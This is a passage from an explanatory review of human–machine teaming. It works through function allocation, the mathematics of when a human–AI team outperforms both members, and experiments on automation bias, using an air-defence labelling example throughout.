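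Automation also moves work from quiet periods to busy ones. Feigh and Pritchett (2014), in *Requirements for effective function allocation*, note that it generally lowers the average workload but can create sudden peaks. If an air traffic controller changes the route, the crew may have to reprogram the autopilot while answering the radio and finding new charts. Partial automation can also interfere with the part the pilot still does. If the pilot is steering by hand and an automatic throttle changes the aircraft's speed, the nose tends to rise or drop, and the pilot has to compensate.

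Automation has removed some work, since airlines used to need at least three people in the cockpit and now need two. But it has also changed the work left for those two. The accidents show that automation makes new kinds of error possible, but not whether those errors are more common than the ones autopilots prevent.

### Designing for interdependence

Dekker and Woods wanted designers to ask how to make people and automation get along together, instead of "who does what". Coactive design is one attempt to turn this into a method. In *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues center it on interdependence, meaning that what each partner can do depends on what the other is doing. The designer works out these dependencies first, then uses them to decide what the machine must be able to do.

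In the air-defence battery, the software and the operator depend on each other to identify aircraft. The software can label an aircraft from radar data, but only the operator hears the pilot answer on the radio. The operator cannot follow 40 tracks at once and needs the software to point out the one that has just left its corridor. A designer who starts from this dependency will include a way to enter what the pilot said and a signal for the track that needs attention. A designer who allocates identification to the software may leave out the way to enter the pilot's answer.

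Three requirements follow from this approach, and they apply to both partners.

- **Observable.** Each partner can see what the other is doing and what state it is in. The operator sees which data a label is based on, and the software has data on which track the operator is handling.
- **Predictable.** Each can anticipate what the other will do next. The operator knows, for instance, that the software will keep a label until new data arrive, and will flag any change.
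- **Directable.** Each can change what the other does. The operator can tell the software to treat a certain corridor as civilian for the next hour without switching it off, and the software can draw the operator's attention to a fast-approaching track.

In *How to make automated systems team players*, Christoffersen and Woods (2002) treat observability and directability as fundamental and want designers to build them in from the beginning. In *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity*, Klein, Feltovich and colleagues (2004) add that people can only work jointly if they can predict one another's attitudes and actions. Much of this predictability comes from small signals. *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a “Team Player” in Joint Human-Agent Activity*, by Klein, Woods and colleagues, lists acknowledging a message, repeating back how you understood it, and showing that you are preparing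 to act. If the operator orders the battery to hold fire on a track, the software could confirm the order and show how it interpreted it, such as "hold for two minutes" or "hold until cancelled". The operator could then correct a misunderstanding before the battery acts on it.

These requirements have drawbacks. Bainbridge pointed out that an operator can follow a computer's decisions only if the computer makes them with methods and at a speed that a person can follow, which may be less efficient. She also cited a study in which computer assistance made the whole system perform worse, because the operators made the decisions anyway and also had to check the computer. Learned software is even harder to make observable. If nobody can state the rule behind a label, the display can show the radar data and the software's confidence, but not a full explanation.

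### Requirements for a good allocation

Feigh and Pritchett keep allocation. They reviewed the problems reported with it and derived five requirements that any division of work should meet, however the designer arrived at it.

1. Each partner can perform every function it receives. This is the part that comparison lists address. Feigh and Pritchett add that designers often give a machine authority to act while a person remains responsible for the outcome. An operator who has to answer for a shot but cannot judge the software's label is in that position.
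2. Each partner can perform all its functions together, including at peak times. The functions should also form a coherent role. Left-over tasks often don't, because they draw on unrelated information.
3. The partners can manage the coordination that the division creates. Every allocation brings its own messages, waiting times and interruptions, and these count as work.
4. The division fits the pace and structure of the work. It should not break up established procedures or make events harder to predict, which is a risk when tasks move between partners during an operation.
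5. The designer chooses the division deliberately and early. Once engineers have built the equipment, changing it may cost so much that the organisation tries to fix a bad allocation with procedures and training.

A battery could meet the first requirement and fail the next two. Suppose the software labels 40 aircraft during a raid and asks the operator to confirm each label. The operator can confirm any single label, but not 40 in a minute while also answering the radio. Feigh and Pritchett say many such problems appear only in simulation or actual operations, so a designer cannot find them all by inspecting a chart of who does what.

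### The advice to drop levels of autonomy

The US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon on technology, took a similar position in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), recommending that the department stop using levels of autonomy to guide design. Levels appear to describe the machine by itself, but people supervise every military system at some point, and the best division of work can change several times within a mission. The board wanted designers to consider instead which decisions belong to whom in the chain from vehicle operator to mission commander, how this changes over the phases of a mission, and what each choice improves and makes worse.

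Levels remained part of military thinking despite the advice. Zacharias reproduced one of the board's charts a few years later, but his own proposal for "flexible autonomy" included levels that shift as needed. Researchers who work with such scales also have doubts. Jamieson and Skraaning agree with David Kaber, who had tested levels of automation in experiments, that the existing models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. Levels still have a use that the board's criticism doesn't address. A commander needs to know whether a battery waits for approval or fires unless someone stops it, and a level is a brief way to describe this. But the designer can't learn from a level what the operator will need to see in order to decide.

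### Teammate or tool

Much of this literature calls the machine a teammate or "team player", and the word has become controversial. Its defenders mainly mean that the machine acts on its own and has to coordinate with people. Neads, Galbreath and Farrell (2021) argue in *From Tools to Teammates*, a study for the Australian Army, that autonomous systems will become team members in a functional sense, as integral to military operations as the soldiers beside them. The study draws on interviews with 17 serving officers and one civilian expert. It is useful evidence of what officers expect from such systems, but it does not test whether treating software as a teammate improves results.

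The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman argues for treating AI as a tool, most fully in *Human-Centered AI* (2022). He holds that computers are unlike people, and that designers who imitate human teamwork neglect what computers do best, such as searching huge databases and presenting the results visually. Describing a computer as a teammate can also obscure who is responsible. He rejects the idea that more automation must mean less human control. In his example, a digital camera sets focus and exposure automatically, but the photographer sees a preview and decides when to take the picture.

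Some who accept the word "team" share part of his concern. Feigh and Pritchett write that automation has no sense of responsibility, feels no shame and does not worry about consequences, so nobody can delegate responsibility to it. Zacharias warns that lifelike faces and fluent conversation may lead people to credit a system with abilities it lacks.

For the air-defence software, the two views might lead to these designs:

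| Design choice | Software as teammate | Software as tool |
|---|---|---|
| Starting an exchange | Software may interrupt with a warning or proposal | Operator asks, apart from alarms set in advance |
| Data about the operator | Software monitors workload and current task | None, beyond the operator's commands |
| Changing who labels which tracks | Software may propose or make the change | Operator makes the change |
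| Form of communication | Messages in ordinary language | Maps, lists, previews and controls |

Either design can be observable, predictable and directable for the operator. They differ mostly in how much initiative the software takes. An unrequested warning might save an airliner that the operator has mislabelled, or it might distract the operator from a missile. Calling the software a teammate or a tool does not predict which version will work better, but a designer can test this by giving the same operators both versions in a simulated raid and comparing their errors and response times.

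### The reply that engineers need a way to start

De Winter and Dodou think critics have treated the Fitts list unfairly. Three decades before Bainbridge, the 1951 report warned that a pilot who relies too much on the autopilot may lose manual skill, and that controllers cannot make good decisions in an emergency unless they understood the traffic just before it. But these warnings are in the body of the report, so an engineer who uses only the list's eleven statements will miss them.

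Their better argument is the practical one that theories of complementarity identify many things to consider but give no way to decide whether to automate a given function. These theories are also hard to test because they make few definite predictions. De Winter and Dodou cite Gavan Lintern's reply to Dekker and his colleagues that nobody who wants to work with engineers can seriously give up on function allocation. Thomas Sheridan, who helped devise the ten levels, also observed that researchers had yet to define human–machine cooperation in useful terms. Practice seems to support their argument. According to *Function Allocation for Humans and Automation in the Context of Team Dynamics*, most methods still begin by comparing the capabilities of people and automation, then turn to matters such as cost, regulation and workers' health.

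In 2004 Dekker and Erik Hollnagel dismissed concepts such as trust in automation as "folk models" without a firm scientific basis. Defenders of the stage model replied that researchers can measure these concepts through behaviour, physiology and questionnaires, and have done so in many experiments. The critics also need such measurements to show how automation has changed the operator's job.

The practical disagreement is smaller than the papers' titles suggest. Feigh and Pritchett's first requirement is a check on capabilities, so comparing the capabilities of people and machines is a reasonable way to draft an allocation. For the battery, scores of 90 and 80 favour giving identification to the software. The designer then has to list the tasks this creates, such as checking labels, entering what pilots say on the radio and taking over when the software fails, and test operators on them in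 a simulator. The tests should include operators who have worked with the software for months.

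## The mathematics of when a combination can beat both partners

Before running a simulator test, a designer can work out how well the operator must do for the team to beat the software. If the team starts from the software's answers, only the operator's changes can make its score differ from the software's.

### Counting overrides

Suppose the software labels 1,000 aircraft and gets 900 right, and the operator then reviews the labels and overrides some of them. If the overrides fix 40 of the 100 errors but spoil 60 right answers, the team scores 900 + 40 − 60 = 880. If they fix 40 and spoil only 20, the team scores 920. The team beats the software only if correct overrides outnumber wrong ones. In the earlier example with 100 aircraft, the operator made 4 correct overrides and 8 wrong ones, so the team scored 86 instead of 90.

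The more accurate the software, the harder it is for an operator to improve on it. The operator who took the team to 920 overrode 40 percent of the software's errors and about 2.2 percent of its right answers. With new software that gets 990 right, the same override rates would fix 4 errors and spoil 22 right answers, for a total of 972, which is fewer than the software gets alone. To improve on a machine with accuracy m, the operator's override rate for wrong answers has to be more than m/(1 − m) times the rate for right ones. That is 9 times at 90 percent accuracy and 99 times at 99 percent.

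Augmentation, which means doing better than the person alone, is much easier than beating both partners. As *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out, someone working with a more accurate AI can improve simply by always following its advice.

Campagner and colleagues turn the counting argument into a theorem. They assume that when the partners agree, the team keeps their shared answer. Synergy then requires that correct overrides of the machine outnumber wrong ones, and that the machine is usually right when the team follows it over the person. If the machine is more accurate than the person, meeting the first requirement guarantees the second.

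The theorem was checked against seven clinical studies. In each, clinicians made a diagnosis, saw the AI's, and then made a final decision. An override here means the clinician kept a diagnosis that the AI disagreed with. The last three columns show the percentage of correct decisions.

| Task | Correct overrides | Wrong overrides | Clinician alone | AI alone | Final decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
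| Knee MRI | 202 | 238 | 76 | 80 | 77 |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 71 | 102 | 59 | 70 | 66 |
| Gastrointestinal bleeding | 410 | 649 | 73 | 83 | 78 |
| Small-bowel lesions | 336 | 350 | 78 | 81 | 80 |
| Spinal X-rays | 45 | 9 | 79 | 78 | 88 |
| Ulcerative colitis | 494 | 345 | 83 | 80 | 84 |
| Colorectal lesions | 954 | 251 | 77 | 73 | 80 |

The three studies in which correct overrides outnumbered wrong ones are also the three with synergy. The large gain for spinal X-rays is based on only 288 decisions, and it occurred even though clinicians sometimes changed their answer when the AI agreed with it. Every study except those on spinal X-rays and colorectal lesions used a simulated AI.

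In the four studies without synergy, clinicians appear to have overruled the AI too readily for how accurate it was. This explanation fits Campagner and colleagues' counts better than their own, a "dominance trap" in which a much stronger AI discourages people from correcting it. In all four studies, clinicians who started out wrong kept their diagnosis more often than they accepted the AI's correct one. When the knee radiologists were wrong at first and the AI was right, they switched in only 46 of 284 cases. When they were right at first and the AI was wrong, they gave up their answer in only 21 of 223.

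### Sensitivity and the best possible combination

Override counts describe an existing team. To calculate the best two partners could achieve together, a designer needs a model of how each one tells hostile aircraft from friendly ones, and signal detection theory provides one.

Suppose the operator gives each aircraft a score for how hostile it looks. Hostile aircraft score higher on average than airliners, but scores vary enough within each group that the two overlap. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d prime", is the distance between the two averages divided by the standard deviation within a group. The operator labels an aircraft hostile if its score is above a cut-off. With a lower cut-off, the operator catches more hostile aircraft and mislabels more airliners, but d′ stays the same. If half the aircraft are hostile, the scores in each group follow a bell curve and the cut-off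 is midway between the averages, the operator labels 77 percent of aircraft correctly at a d′ of 1.5 and 84 percent at a d′ of 2.0.

Now suppose the operator has a d′ of 1.5, the software has a d′ of 2.0, and their errors are independent. The best combination multiplies each score by its source's d′ and adds the results. With scores in standard deviations, the average sums for hostile and friendly aircraft differ by 1.5 × 1.5 + 2.0 × 2.0 = 6.25. Because independent errors partly cancel, the standard deviation of the sum is only √(1.5² + 2.0²) = 2.5. Dividing 6.25 by 2.5 gives a team d′ of 2.5. For any two sensitivities a and b, the team d′ is √(a² + b²).

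In practice both partners may misread the same aircraft, for instance because it flies an unusual route. The error correlation ρ measures how far their scores err together on aircraft of the same kind. It is 0 for independent errors and 1 for identical ones. The best team then has

(team d′)² = (a² + b² − 2ρab) / (1 − ρ²)

| Error correlation ρ | Team d′ | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 89% |
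| 0.5 | 2.08 | 85% |
| 0.75 | 2.0 | 84% |

At 0.75 the team does no better than the software alone. Rearranging the formula shows why:

(team d′)² = b² + (a − ρb)² / (1 − ρ²)

If b is the software's d′, the second term is what the operator adds. It is zero when ρ equals a/b, which is 1.5/2.0 = 0.75 here. At that value, the software's score already contains all the useful information in the operator's, so the best weight for the operator's score is zero.

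The team improves again above that point, reaching about 2.1 at a correlation of 0.9. The partners now make such similar errors that the operator's score is useful mainly for estimating the shared error, which the team can subtract from the software's score. *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022) derives an expression of the same form with the same turning point. Exploiting this effect would take a program with accurate estimates of the correlation and both sensitivities, because an operator could hardly do it by judgment alone.

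The formula gives an upper limit, and experiments are needed to measure how far people fall below it. Reaching that limit requires combining both partners' full scores, not just their labels, with the right weights. With equal weights, the same pair would reach 2.47 at a correlation of 0 but only 1.87 at 0.75, which is worse than the software alone. Equal weights also hurt performance when one partner is much weaker. Combining the software with an operator whose d′ is 0.5 would give 1.77, compared with 2.0 for the software alone, even if their errors were independent.

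*A new measure of group decision-making efficiency* reports a similar result in pairs of people detecting faint stripes. Working together raised their sensitivity if the two were about equally sensitive, and lowered it if they were not. Giving both opinions equal weight would produce this result, but so could other causes.

### How similar the errors of people and machines are

Steyvers and colleagues estimated error correlations for image recognition. They had 145 people and five neural networks sort 1,200 photographs, each at four levels of distortion, into 16 categories such as boats, bears and ovens. The participants also rated their confidence as low, medium or high. A statistical model combined the judgements, so no participant had to decide whether to accept a network's answer.

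The correlation was about 0.4 between a person and a network, about 0.7 between two people, and 0.65 to 0.75 between two networks. For two partners who each have a d′ of 2.0, lowering the correlation from 0.7 to 0.4 raises the team d′ predicted by the formula from 2.17 to 2.39.

A person could therefore gain more from a less accurate network than from a second person. Steyvers and colleagues use "complementarity" to mean that a mixed pair beats both a pair of people and a pair of networks, which is a different test from synergy. Mixed pairs passed the complementarity test only when the person and the network were about equally accurate.

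Confidence ratings helped too. On the most distorted images, mixed pairs were right 74.8 percent of the time when the model used both partners' confidence and corrected for their typical mistakes in each category, and 63.6 percent when it did neither. The networks date from the 2010s, so the correlation of 0.4 may not hold for newer systems, and it can't be assumed for radar tracks.

In *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) claim that no rule for combining the partners' answers and confidence can produce synergy when the correlation between their errors is above a certain threshold. They tested this on 4,000 pairings of a person and a model from the same image data. Pairs below the threshold gained 4.2 percent on average, while those above it gained 0.3 percent, which could be chance. This supports the general point that teams gain less when the partners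 make similar errors.

The exact threshold is doubtful, however. For two equally accurate partners, Guo and colleagues set the threshold roughly equal to the partners' accuracy, so it should rise as the partners improve. Yet they also write that near-perfect partners need a correlation close to zero. At 80 percent accuracy, their formula gives a threshold of 3.2, but no correlation can exceed 1. They say the formula is exact only near 50 percent accuracy, but they apply the rule to partners who are right 75 or 80 percent of the time.

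Guo and colleagues' claim of impossibility also conflicts with the d′ formula, under which two equal partners gain something whenever the correlation between their scores is below 1. Guo and colleagues measure the correlation between wrong answers instead, but the conflict remains, because two equal partners who sometimes err on different cases cannot have perfectly correlated scores.

### Conditions for synergy

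The override counts and the d′ formula lead to the same conditions:

- **The partners make different errors.** In the earlier example, operator and software were both wrong on 4 of 100 aircraft. Even someone who always chose the right partner would therefore reach only 96.
- **Each has information the other lacks.** This can be a separate source, such as a pilot's answer on the radio, or an independent reading of the same radar track.
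- **The team can tell who is right on this case.** Operator and software disagreed on 22 aircraft. Someone who tossed a coin each time would get about 11 of them right, for a total of 85, halfway between the partners' own scores.

Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, express the last condition as an inequality. They divide the work into kinds of case. The person and the algorithm each have a typical error on each kind, and the team's error on that kind is a weighted average of the two. In their example, a doctor and an algorithm grade the severity of a disease in two equally large groups of patients, and errors are measured in grades.

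| Patients | Doctor's error | Algorithm's error | Weight on the doctor | Team's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 1.15 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| Second group | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

The team beats both partners because it gives more weight to the better partner in each group. If the partners' errors differ less between groups, at 1.00 and 0.50 for the doctor and 0.35 and 0.65 for the algorithm, the same weights give an average error of 0.53, slightly worse than the algorithm alone. If the team also gives more weight to the worse partner in each group, with weights on the doctor of 0.9 and 0.1, its average error rises to 0.79, worse than either partner alone.

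Let H and A be the average errors of the person and the algorithm, h and a their errors on a given kind of case, and w the weight on the person. If the algorithm is better on average, synergy requires

(H − A) × (average of w) < Cov(w, a − h)

The left side is the loss from giving weight to the less accurate partner. The covariance on the right measures how closely that weight follows the algorithm's weak spots. In the table, the loss is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125 and the covariance is 0.175. The difference of 0.05 is the team's gain over the algorithm.

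A team therefore cannot achieve synergy if the weight is the same on every kind of case, or if one partner is at least as good as the other on all of them. These results assume that the team does no better on any kind of case than the partner who is better at that kind. This assumption can fail when the partners pool their evidence. If their errors are independent, an operator with a d′ of 1.5 on every kind of aircraft and software with a d′ of 2.0 could together reach 2.5 on all of them. So if the software is better at everything, the team cannot achieve synergy by only choosing between the partners or averaging their performance, but it might by combining their evidence.

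Both partners may find the same cases hard. Donahue and colleagues give an example with two groups of cases, in which the doctor's errors are 1.48 and 0.02, and the algorithm's are 0.53 and 0.47, so both do worse in the first group. With the weights from the table, the team again averages 0.45.

Under the same assumptions, a team that achieves synergy still does no better, and may do worse, than the person alone on at least one kind of case. For the second group of patients in the table, the error rises from 0.35 to 0.46. In air defence, the team might make fewer errors overall while light civil aircraft, which the operator used to recognise easily, face a higher risk.

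### Why confidence is not enough

*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) shows that settling disagreements by following the more confident partner can fail even if both partners are perfectly calibrated. For example, if a calibrated partner gives each of a group of aircraft a 90 percent chance of being hostile, 90 percent of them are. In the paper's model, a fixed rule turns the two partners' probabilities into one label.

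Here is an invented case with 150 aircraft:

| Operator's probability of "hostile" | Software's probability | Aircraft | Actually hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 90 | 90 |
| 90% | 40% | 10 | 0 |
| 40% | 90% | 10 | 0 |
| 40% | 40% | 40 | 20 |

Suppose an operator and a software system each estimate the chance that each of 150 aircraft is hostile. Each gives 100 aircraft a 90 percent chance, and 90 of those are hostile. Each gives the other 50 a 40 percent chance, and 20 of those are hostile. Both partners are therefore calibrated, meaning their probabilities match how often the aircraft are hostile, and each alone labels 120 aircraft correctly. They disagree on 20 aircraft, none of which is hostile. A team that follows the more confident partner calls all 20 hostile and labels only 110 of the 150 correctly. Averaging the two probabilities gives 65 percent for those 20 aircraft and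 leads to the same mistakes.

The partners' 90 percent figure is accurate across all the aircraft they give it to, but not among those where the other partner disagrees. Someone who had kept records of both partners' answers would know this. The rule "label disputed aircraft friendly" would get 130 right and beat both partners, but it would fail in a setting where the disputed aircraft were mostly hostile.

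Peng and colleagues prove that this problem affects every fixed rule of this type. A rule that never does worse than the less accurate partner in any possible setting must in effect always follow the same partner. The exception is when a calibrated partner is completely certain, because no further information can change a true probability of 0 or 1. This suggests that it is safe to let one partner decide and the other override only obvious errors. For example, an operator might override a "hostile" label for an aircraft that just took off from the battery's own airfield. The guarantee doesn't hold if the overriding partner is only 95 percent sure, and people who feel certain are sometimes wrong.

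The theorem concerns guarantees, so it does not show that synergy is rare. Campagner and colleagues overstate it when they write that synergy is generally impossible for such rules. A rule can work very well in one setting and still fail in another that a mathematician constructs. The lesson is that the designer needs something beyond each partner's confidence. Peng and colleagues suggest either independent errors or data on how the partners' answers and the truth go together. They note that nobody can ensure independence between a person and an algorithm, so the designer has to rely on the data.

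### Routing each case to one partner

Deferral is a form of delegation in which a program, the router, decides which partner judges each case. Suppose the software alone labels 900 of 1,000 aircraft correctly, and the router sends the 200 most uncertain ones to the operator. The software would have labelled 120 of those correctly, and it labels 780 of the remaining 800 correctly. The team scores 930 if the operator labels 150 of the 200 correctly, but 890 if the operator finds the same aircraft hard and labels only 110 correctly.

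An operator who is less accurate than the software overall can still raise the team's score by being more accurate on the cases transferred from the software. But a router that uses only the software's uncertainty can send the operator cases on which the operator does even worse than the software. To avoid this, the router needs records in which both partners judged the same aircraft and someone later established the truth.

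Researchers call training a router on such records "learning to defer", and Campagner and colleagues trace the approach to work by Madras and others in 2018. Peng and colleagues describe a related method that looks for groups of cases one partner cannot tell apart, then uses the other's judgement to separate them. For example, two aircraft with identical radar data might differ in what their pilots say on the radio. Guo and colleagues cite a 2023 proof that finding the best pair of classifier and router is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large problem of this kind in reasonable time. Designers therefore have to accept approximations.

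Deferral saves the operator time, since they review 200 tracks instead of 1,000. But the team gives up having a second opinion on every case and any gain from pooling evidence. The operator also gets less practice, as Bainbridge warned, so the score of 150 out of 200 may fall.

### What past synergy is evidence of

All these calculations require the right answers, which the operator does not have when an aircraft appears on the screen. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, argue that a record of synergy is still useful in that case as evidence about the process that produced the decisions. If a team has repeatedly done better than either member alone, outsiders such as patients or regulators have some reason to accept its next answer, though new evidence can defeat that reason.

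The argument builds on reliabilism, the philosophical view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually gives correct results. Ferrario and colleagues treat the person, the machine and their way of working together as one such process. A record of synergy supports the claim that the process would have been less reliable with either partner alone.

Synergy is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliability. If the software never made a mistake, a team that always followed it would be completely reliable, but it wouldn't have synergy because no team could beat the software. Synergy isn't sufficient because it only compares the team with its members. An air-defence team that labels 60 percent of aircraft correctly has synergy if its members manage 50 and 55 percent alone, but it still mislabels 40 percent, which is too many for airliners to fly safely nearby. Ferrario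 and colleagues therefore want other evidence as well, such as tests under the conditions of use, training for the people involved, and monitoring after each software update.

They also recommend weighing the gain against its cost. If Δ is the reduction in error compared with the better partner and c is the cost of working together, the net gain is Δ − λc, where λ is the smallest improvement an organisation demands for each unit of cost. If the operator in the team that raised the score from 900 to 920 spent 10 hours on reviews, the team gained two extra correct labels an hour. A commander who could prevent three errors an hour by assigning the operator to other work would set λ above two and let the software label the aircraft alone. λ depends on how much the organisation values avoiding an error, so it cannot be derived mathematically.

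## Experiments with people who receive advice from an imperfect machine

A program can give two scores the right weights and add them. An operator who sees "hostile" beside a radar track has to combine that label with their own assessment by judgement, often within seconds and without knowing how accurate the software is. Psychologists have run many experiments on how close people come to the best possible combination.

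### Misuse and disuse

In the usual experiment, participants judge a long series of similar cases, such as whether an image contains a target. They judge some of them alone, which gives a baseline, and others with advice from an automated aid. The experimenter knows the right answers and fixes the aid's reliability in advance. An aid with 93 percent reliability, for example, gives wrong advice on 7 cases in 100. Every piece of advice then has one of four outcomes:

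| | Person follows the advice | Person rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| Aid is right | Appropriate reliance | Disuse |
| Aid is wrong | Misuse | Correct rejection |

Automation bias, one cause of misuse, is the tendency to rely on automation against other available evidence. People make an error of commission when they follow a wrong recommendation, such as accepting a "hostile" label for an airliner despite hearing its pilot on the radio. They make an error of omission when they miss something the automation fails to flag, such as an approaching missile that is visible on the screen when the software raises no alarm. The opposite tendency is algorithm aversion, in which people prefer their own judgement despite evidence that the algorithm is more reliable.

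### When an aid is worse than none

In 2007, Wickens and Dixon pooled earlier experiments and concluded that an aid with a reliability below about 70 percent left people worse off than no aid. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, cite this work but put the threshold at around 75 percent, or a d′ of 1.35. They add that when the aid is more reliable than the person, the two together do better than the person alone but worse than if the person always followed the aid (augmentation without synergy). People depend on an aid less as it gets worse, but they may still depend on it below the threshold, when they would do better to ignore it.

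An aid that is less accurate than its operator can raise or lower the team's score, depending on how the operator uses it. Suppose an operator labels 80 percent of aircraft correctly and an aid labels 70 percent correctly, with independent errors. If the operator settles disagreements by tossing a coin, the team gets 75 percent right, the average of the two scores. If the operator instead gives each judgment the best weight, the team gets 84 percent right.

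The threshold also depends on the person. If someone tosses a coin to decide whether to follow the aid, the aid does harm whenever it is less accurate than they are. An expert who scores 90 percent alone would lose accuracy by using an 80 percent aid this way, while a novice who scores 60 percent would gain. The 70 percent figure is therefore a reasonable warning about weak aids, but an aid that exceeds it still needs testing with its actual users.

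### How far people fall short of the optimum

In *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, Bartlett and McCarley (2017) measured how much people gain from a good aid. Participants looked at random patterns of blue and orange dots and decided which colour was dominant. The task was hard because each dot had only a 52 percent chance of being the dominant colour. For the first of three experiments, the researchers recruited 40 people at Flinders University in Australia and paid each of them 10 Australian dollars for about 45 minutes. The aid was 93 percent reliable.

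Bartlett and McCarley compared the aided participants' performance with the predictions of seven rules for combining two judgements. The table applies the rules to an invented participant who gets 80 percent right alone, a d′ of 1.68. The aid alone has a d′ of 2.95. The calculation assumes that the participant and the aid make independent errors and that neither favours one colour.

| Rule | How the team decides | Team d′ |
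|---|---|---|
| Optimal weighting | Adds both scores, weighted by each partner's sensitivity | 3.40 |
| Uniform weighting | Adds both scores with equal weights | 3.28 |
| Contingent criterion, at its best | Person requires less evidence for the aid's answer and more for the other | 3.09 |
| Best decides | Always follows the more sensitive partner | 2.95 |
| Either says yes | Answers "blue" if at least one partner does | 2.85 |
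| Probability matching | Follows the aid on a random 93 percent of cases and the person on the rest | 2.82 |
| Coin flip | Settles each disagreement at random | 2.21 |

The real participants came closest to the two least efficient rules. Those two rules always do worse than a superior aid on its own, so the participants would have done better by copying the aid every time.

The contingent criterion rule describes how to make good use of an aid's yes-or-no advice. When a 93 percent reliable aid labels an aircraft hostile, and half of all aircraft are hostile, the odds that it is right are 93 to 7. An operator should reject the label only if their own evidence favours "friendly" by more than about 13 to 1. Bartlett and McCarley cite several experiments in which people adjusted their standard of evidence in the right direction, but too little. They caution that this does not prove people use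 such a rule, because anyone who tends to agree with the aid will appear to shift their standard.

The same calculation shows why a count of misuse can mislead. Suppose the invented participant judges 1,000 cases, and the aid is wrong on 70 of them. Under the best version of the contingent criterion rule, the participant would follow 53 of the 70 wrong answers and reject only 8 of the 930 right ones, making 61 errors. Someone who tossed a coin at each disagreement would misuse the aid less, following only 42 wrong answers, but would also reject 93 right ones and make 135 errors. A person with weak evidence of their own should usually follow a good aid, so following wrong advice is not necessarily a sign of bias.

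Later experiments found similar shortfalls. In *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task* (2024), participants decided whether two face images showed the same person, and their results again came closest to the least efficient rules. *Leaving money on the table* (2023), an experiment with 127 participants, varied the reliability of the aid and the difficulty of the task. People fell furthest below the optimum when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest, which is when they had most to gain from advice. The paper attributes much of this to disuse, because participants did not increase their dependence on the aid enough as it improved or the task became harder.

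People can also look efficient because the aid is poor. In *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, Bartlett and McCarley tested aids with reliabilities of 60, 85 and 96 percent. Only the two better aids helped people tell the cases apart. Yet Bartlett's doctoral thesis, *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use* (2018), reports that aided performance came closer to the optimum as reliability fell. This happens because the best way to use a worthless aid is to ignore it. If the invented participant with a d′ of 1.68 ignored all three aids, they would reach 96 percent of the optimal d′ with the worst aid, 63 percent with the middle one and 43 percent with the best. Closeness to the optimum is therefore a poor measure for choosing between aids. The most reliable aid may produce the best team even though its users waste most of its value.

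### Telling friend from foe

Combat identification means deciding, before firing, whether a person or vehicle is friendly. In one type of aid, a device on a soldier's rifle sends a signal, and a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet replies. A reply is strong evidence that the person is a friend, but the lack of one is weaker evidence of an enemy, since the person could also be a civilian or a friend with a broken transponder. A soldier who knows only the aid's overall reliability may trust both results equally.

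Wang, Jamieson and Hollands tested a combat-identification aid in 2009. Bartlett and McCarley list that study among those in which people adjusted to the aid's advice less than its reliability justified. This result suggests that the weakness seen in the dot experiments also appears in a more military task.

Hollands told Motherboard about related work at Defence Research and Development Canada, a government agency, for its article *Can Soldiers Trust Guns That Tell Them Where to Shoot*. Before each session, the researchers told participants how reliable an automatic target detector was, usually between 50 and 100 percent, and how likely it was to pick out a soldier or a civilian. He wrote that people detected targets much better with the detector, whichever way it was biased, and that when they knew about the bias, they were also more likely to identify targets in line with it.

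This second result may not be good. Suppose a detector sees 100 enemies and 100 civilians, and labels 95 of the enemies and 35 of the civilians as enemies. It is right 80 percent of the time, but only 73 percent of its "enemy" labels are correct, compared with 93 percent of its "civilian" labels. A soldier who knows that the detector is biased towards "enemy" should check those labels more carefully. A soldier who follows the bias more closely could put more civilians at risk. Hollands's email does not give the error rates needed to tell whether that happened.

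### Nine thousand people identifying aircraft

Most of these experiments had small samples from a single country. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. The samples were representative of all adults except in China and Russia, where they covered only urban adults.

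Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they judged ten aircraft in 10 or 7 seconds each, with some features partly or fully hidden. They gave an answer, received a recommendation, and could then change their answer. The recommendation came from either a human analyst or an AI algorithm. The instructions said that the adviser had either "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested and trained. In a control condition, participants received no advice and their first answer was final.

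Horowitz and Kahn predicted that people who know nothing about AI would distrust it, people who know a little would trust it too much, and people who know a lot would fall in between. The prediction about people who know a little comes from the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with slight knowledge of a subject overestimate how well they understand it. To test the prediction, Horowitz and Kahn combined quiz answers, familiarity with AI from news or friends, and experience of programming and AI applications into a background index. The table shows their statistical models' estimates of the probability that a participant changed their answer after advice from the AI.

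| Measure | At the lowest level | At the peak | At the highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| Combined background | 20% | 25% | 16% |

The rise and fall appears on every measure, which supports the general shape of the prediction. But the most informed people fall between the other two groups only on the familiarity measure. On the other measures, they changed their answers less often than people with the least background, whom the theory describes as averse to AI. The right-hand end of the curve is also based on few people, since three quarters of participants scored below about 0.31 on an index that ran to almost 0.9, and only 25 participants answered both quiz questions correctly.

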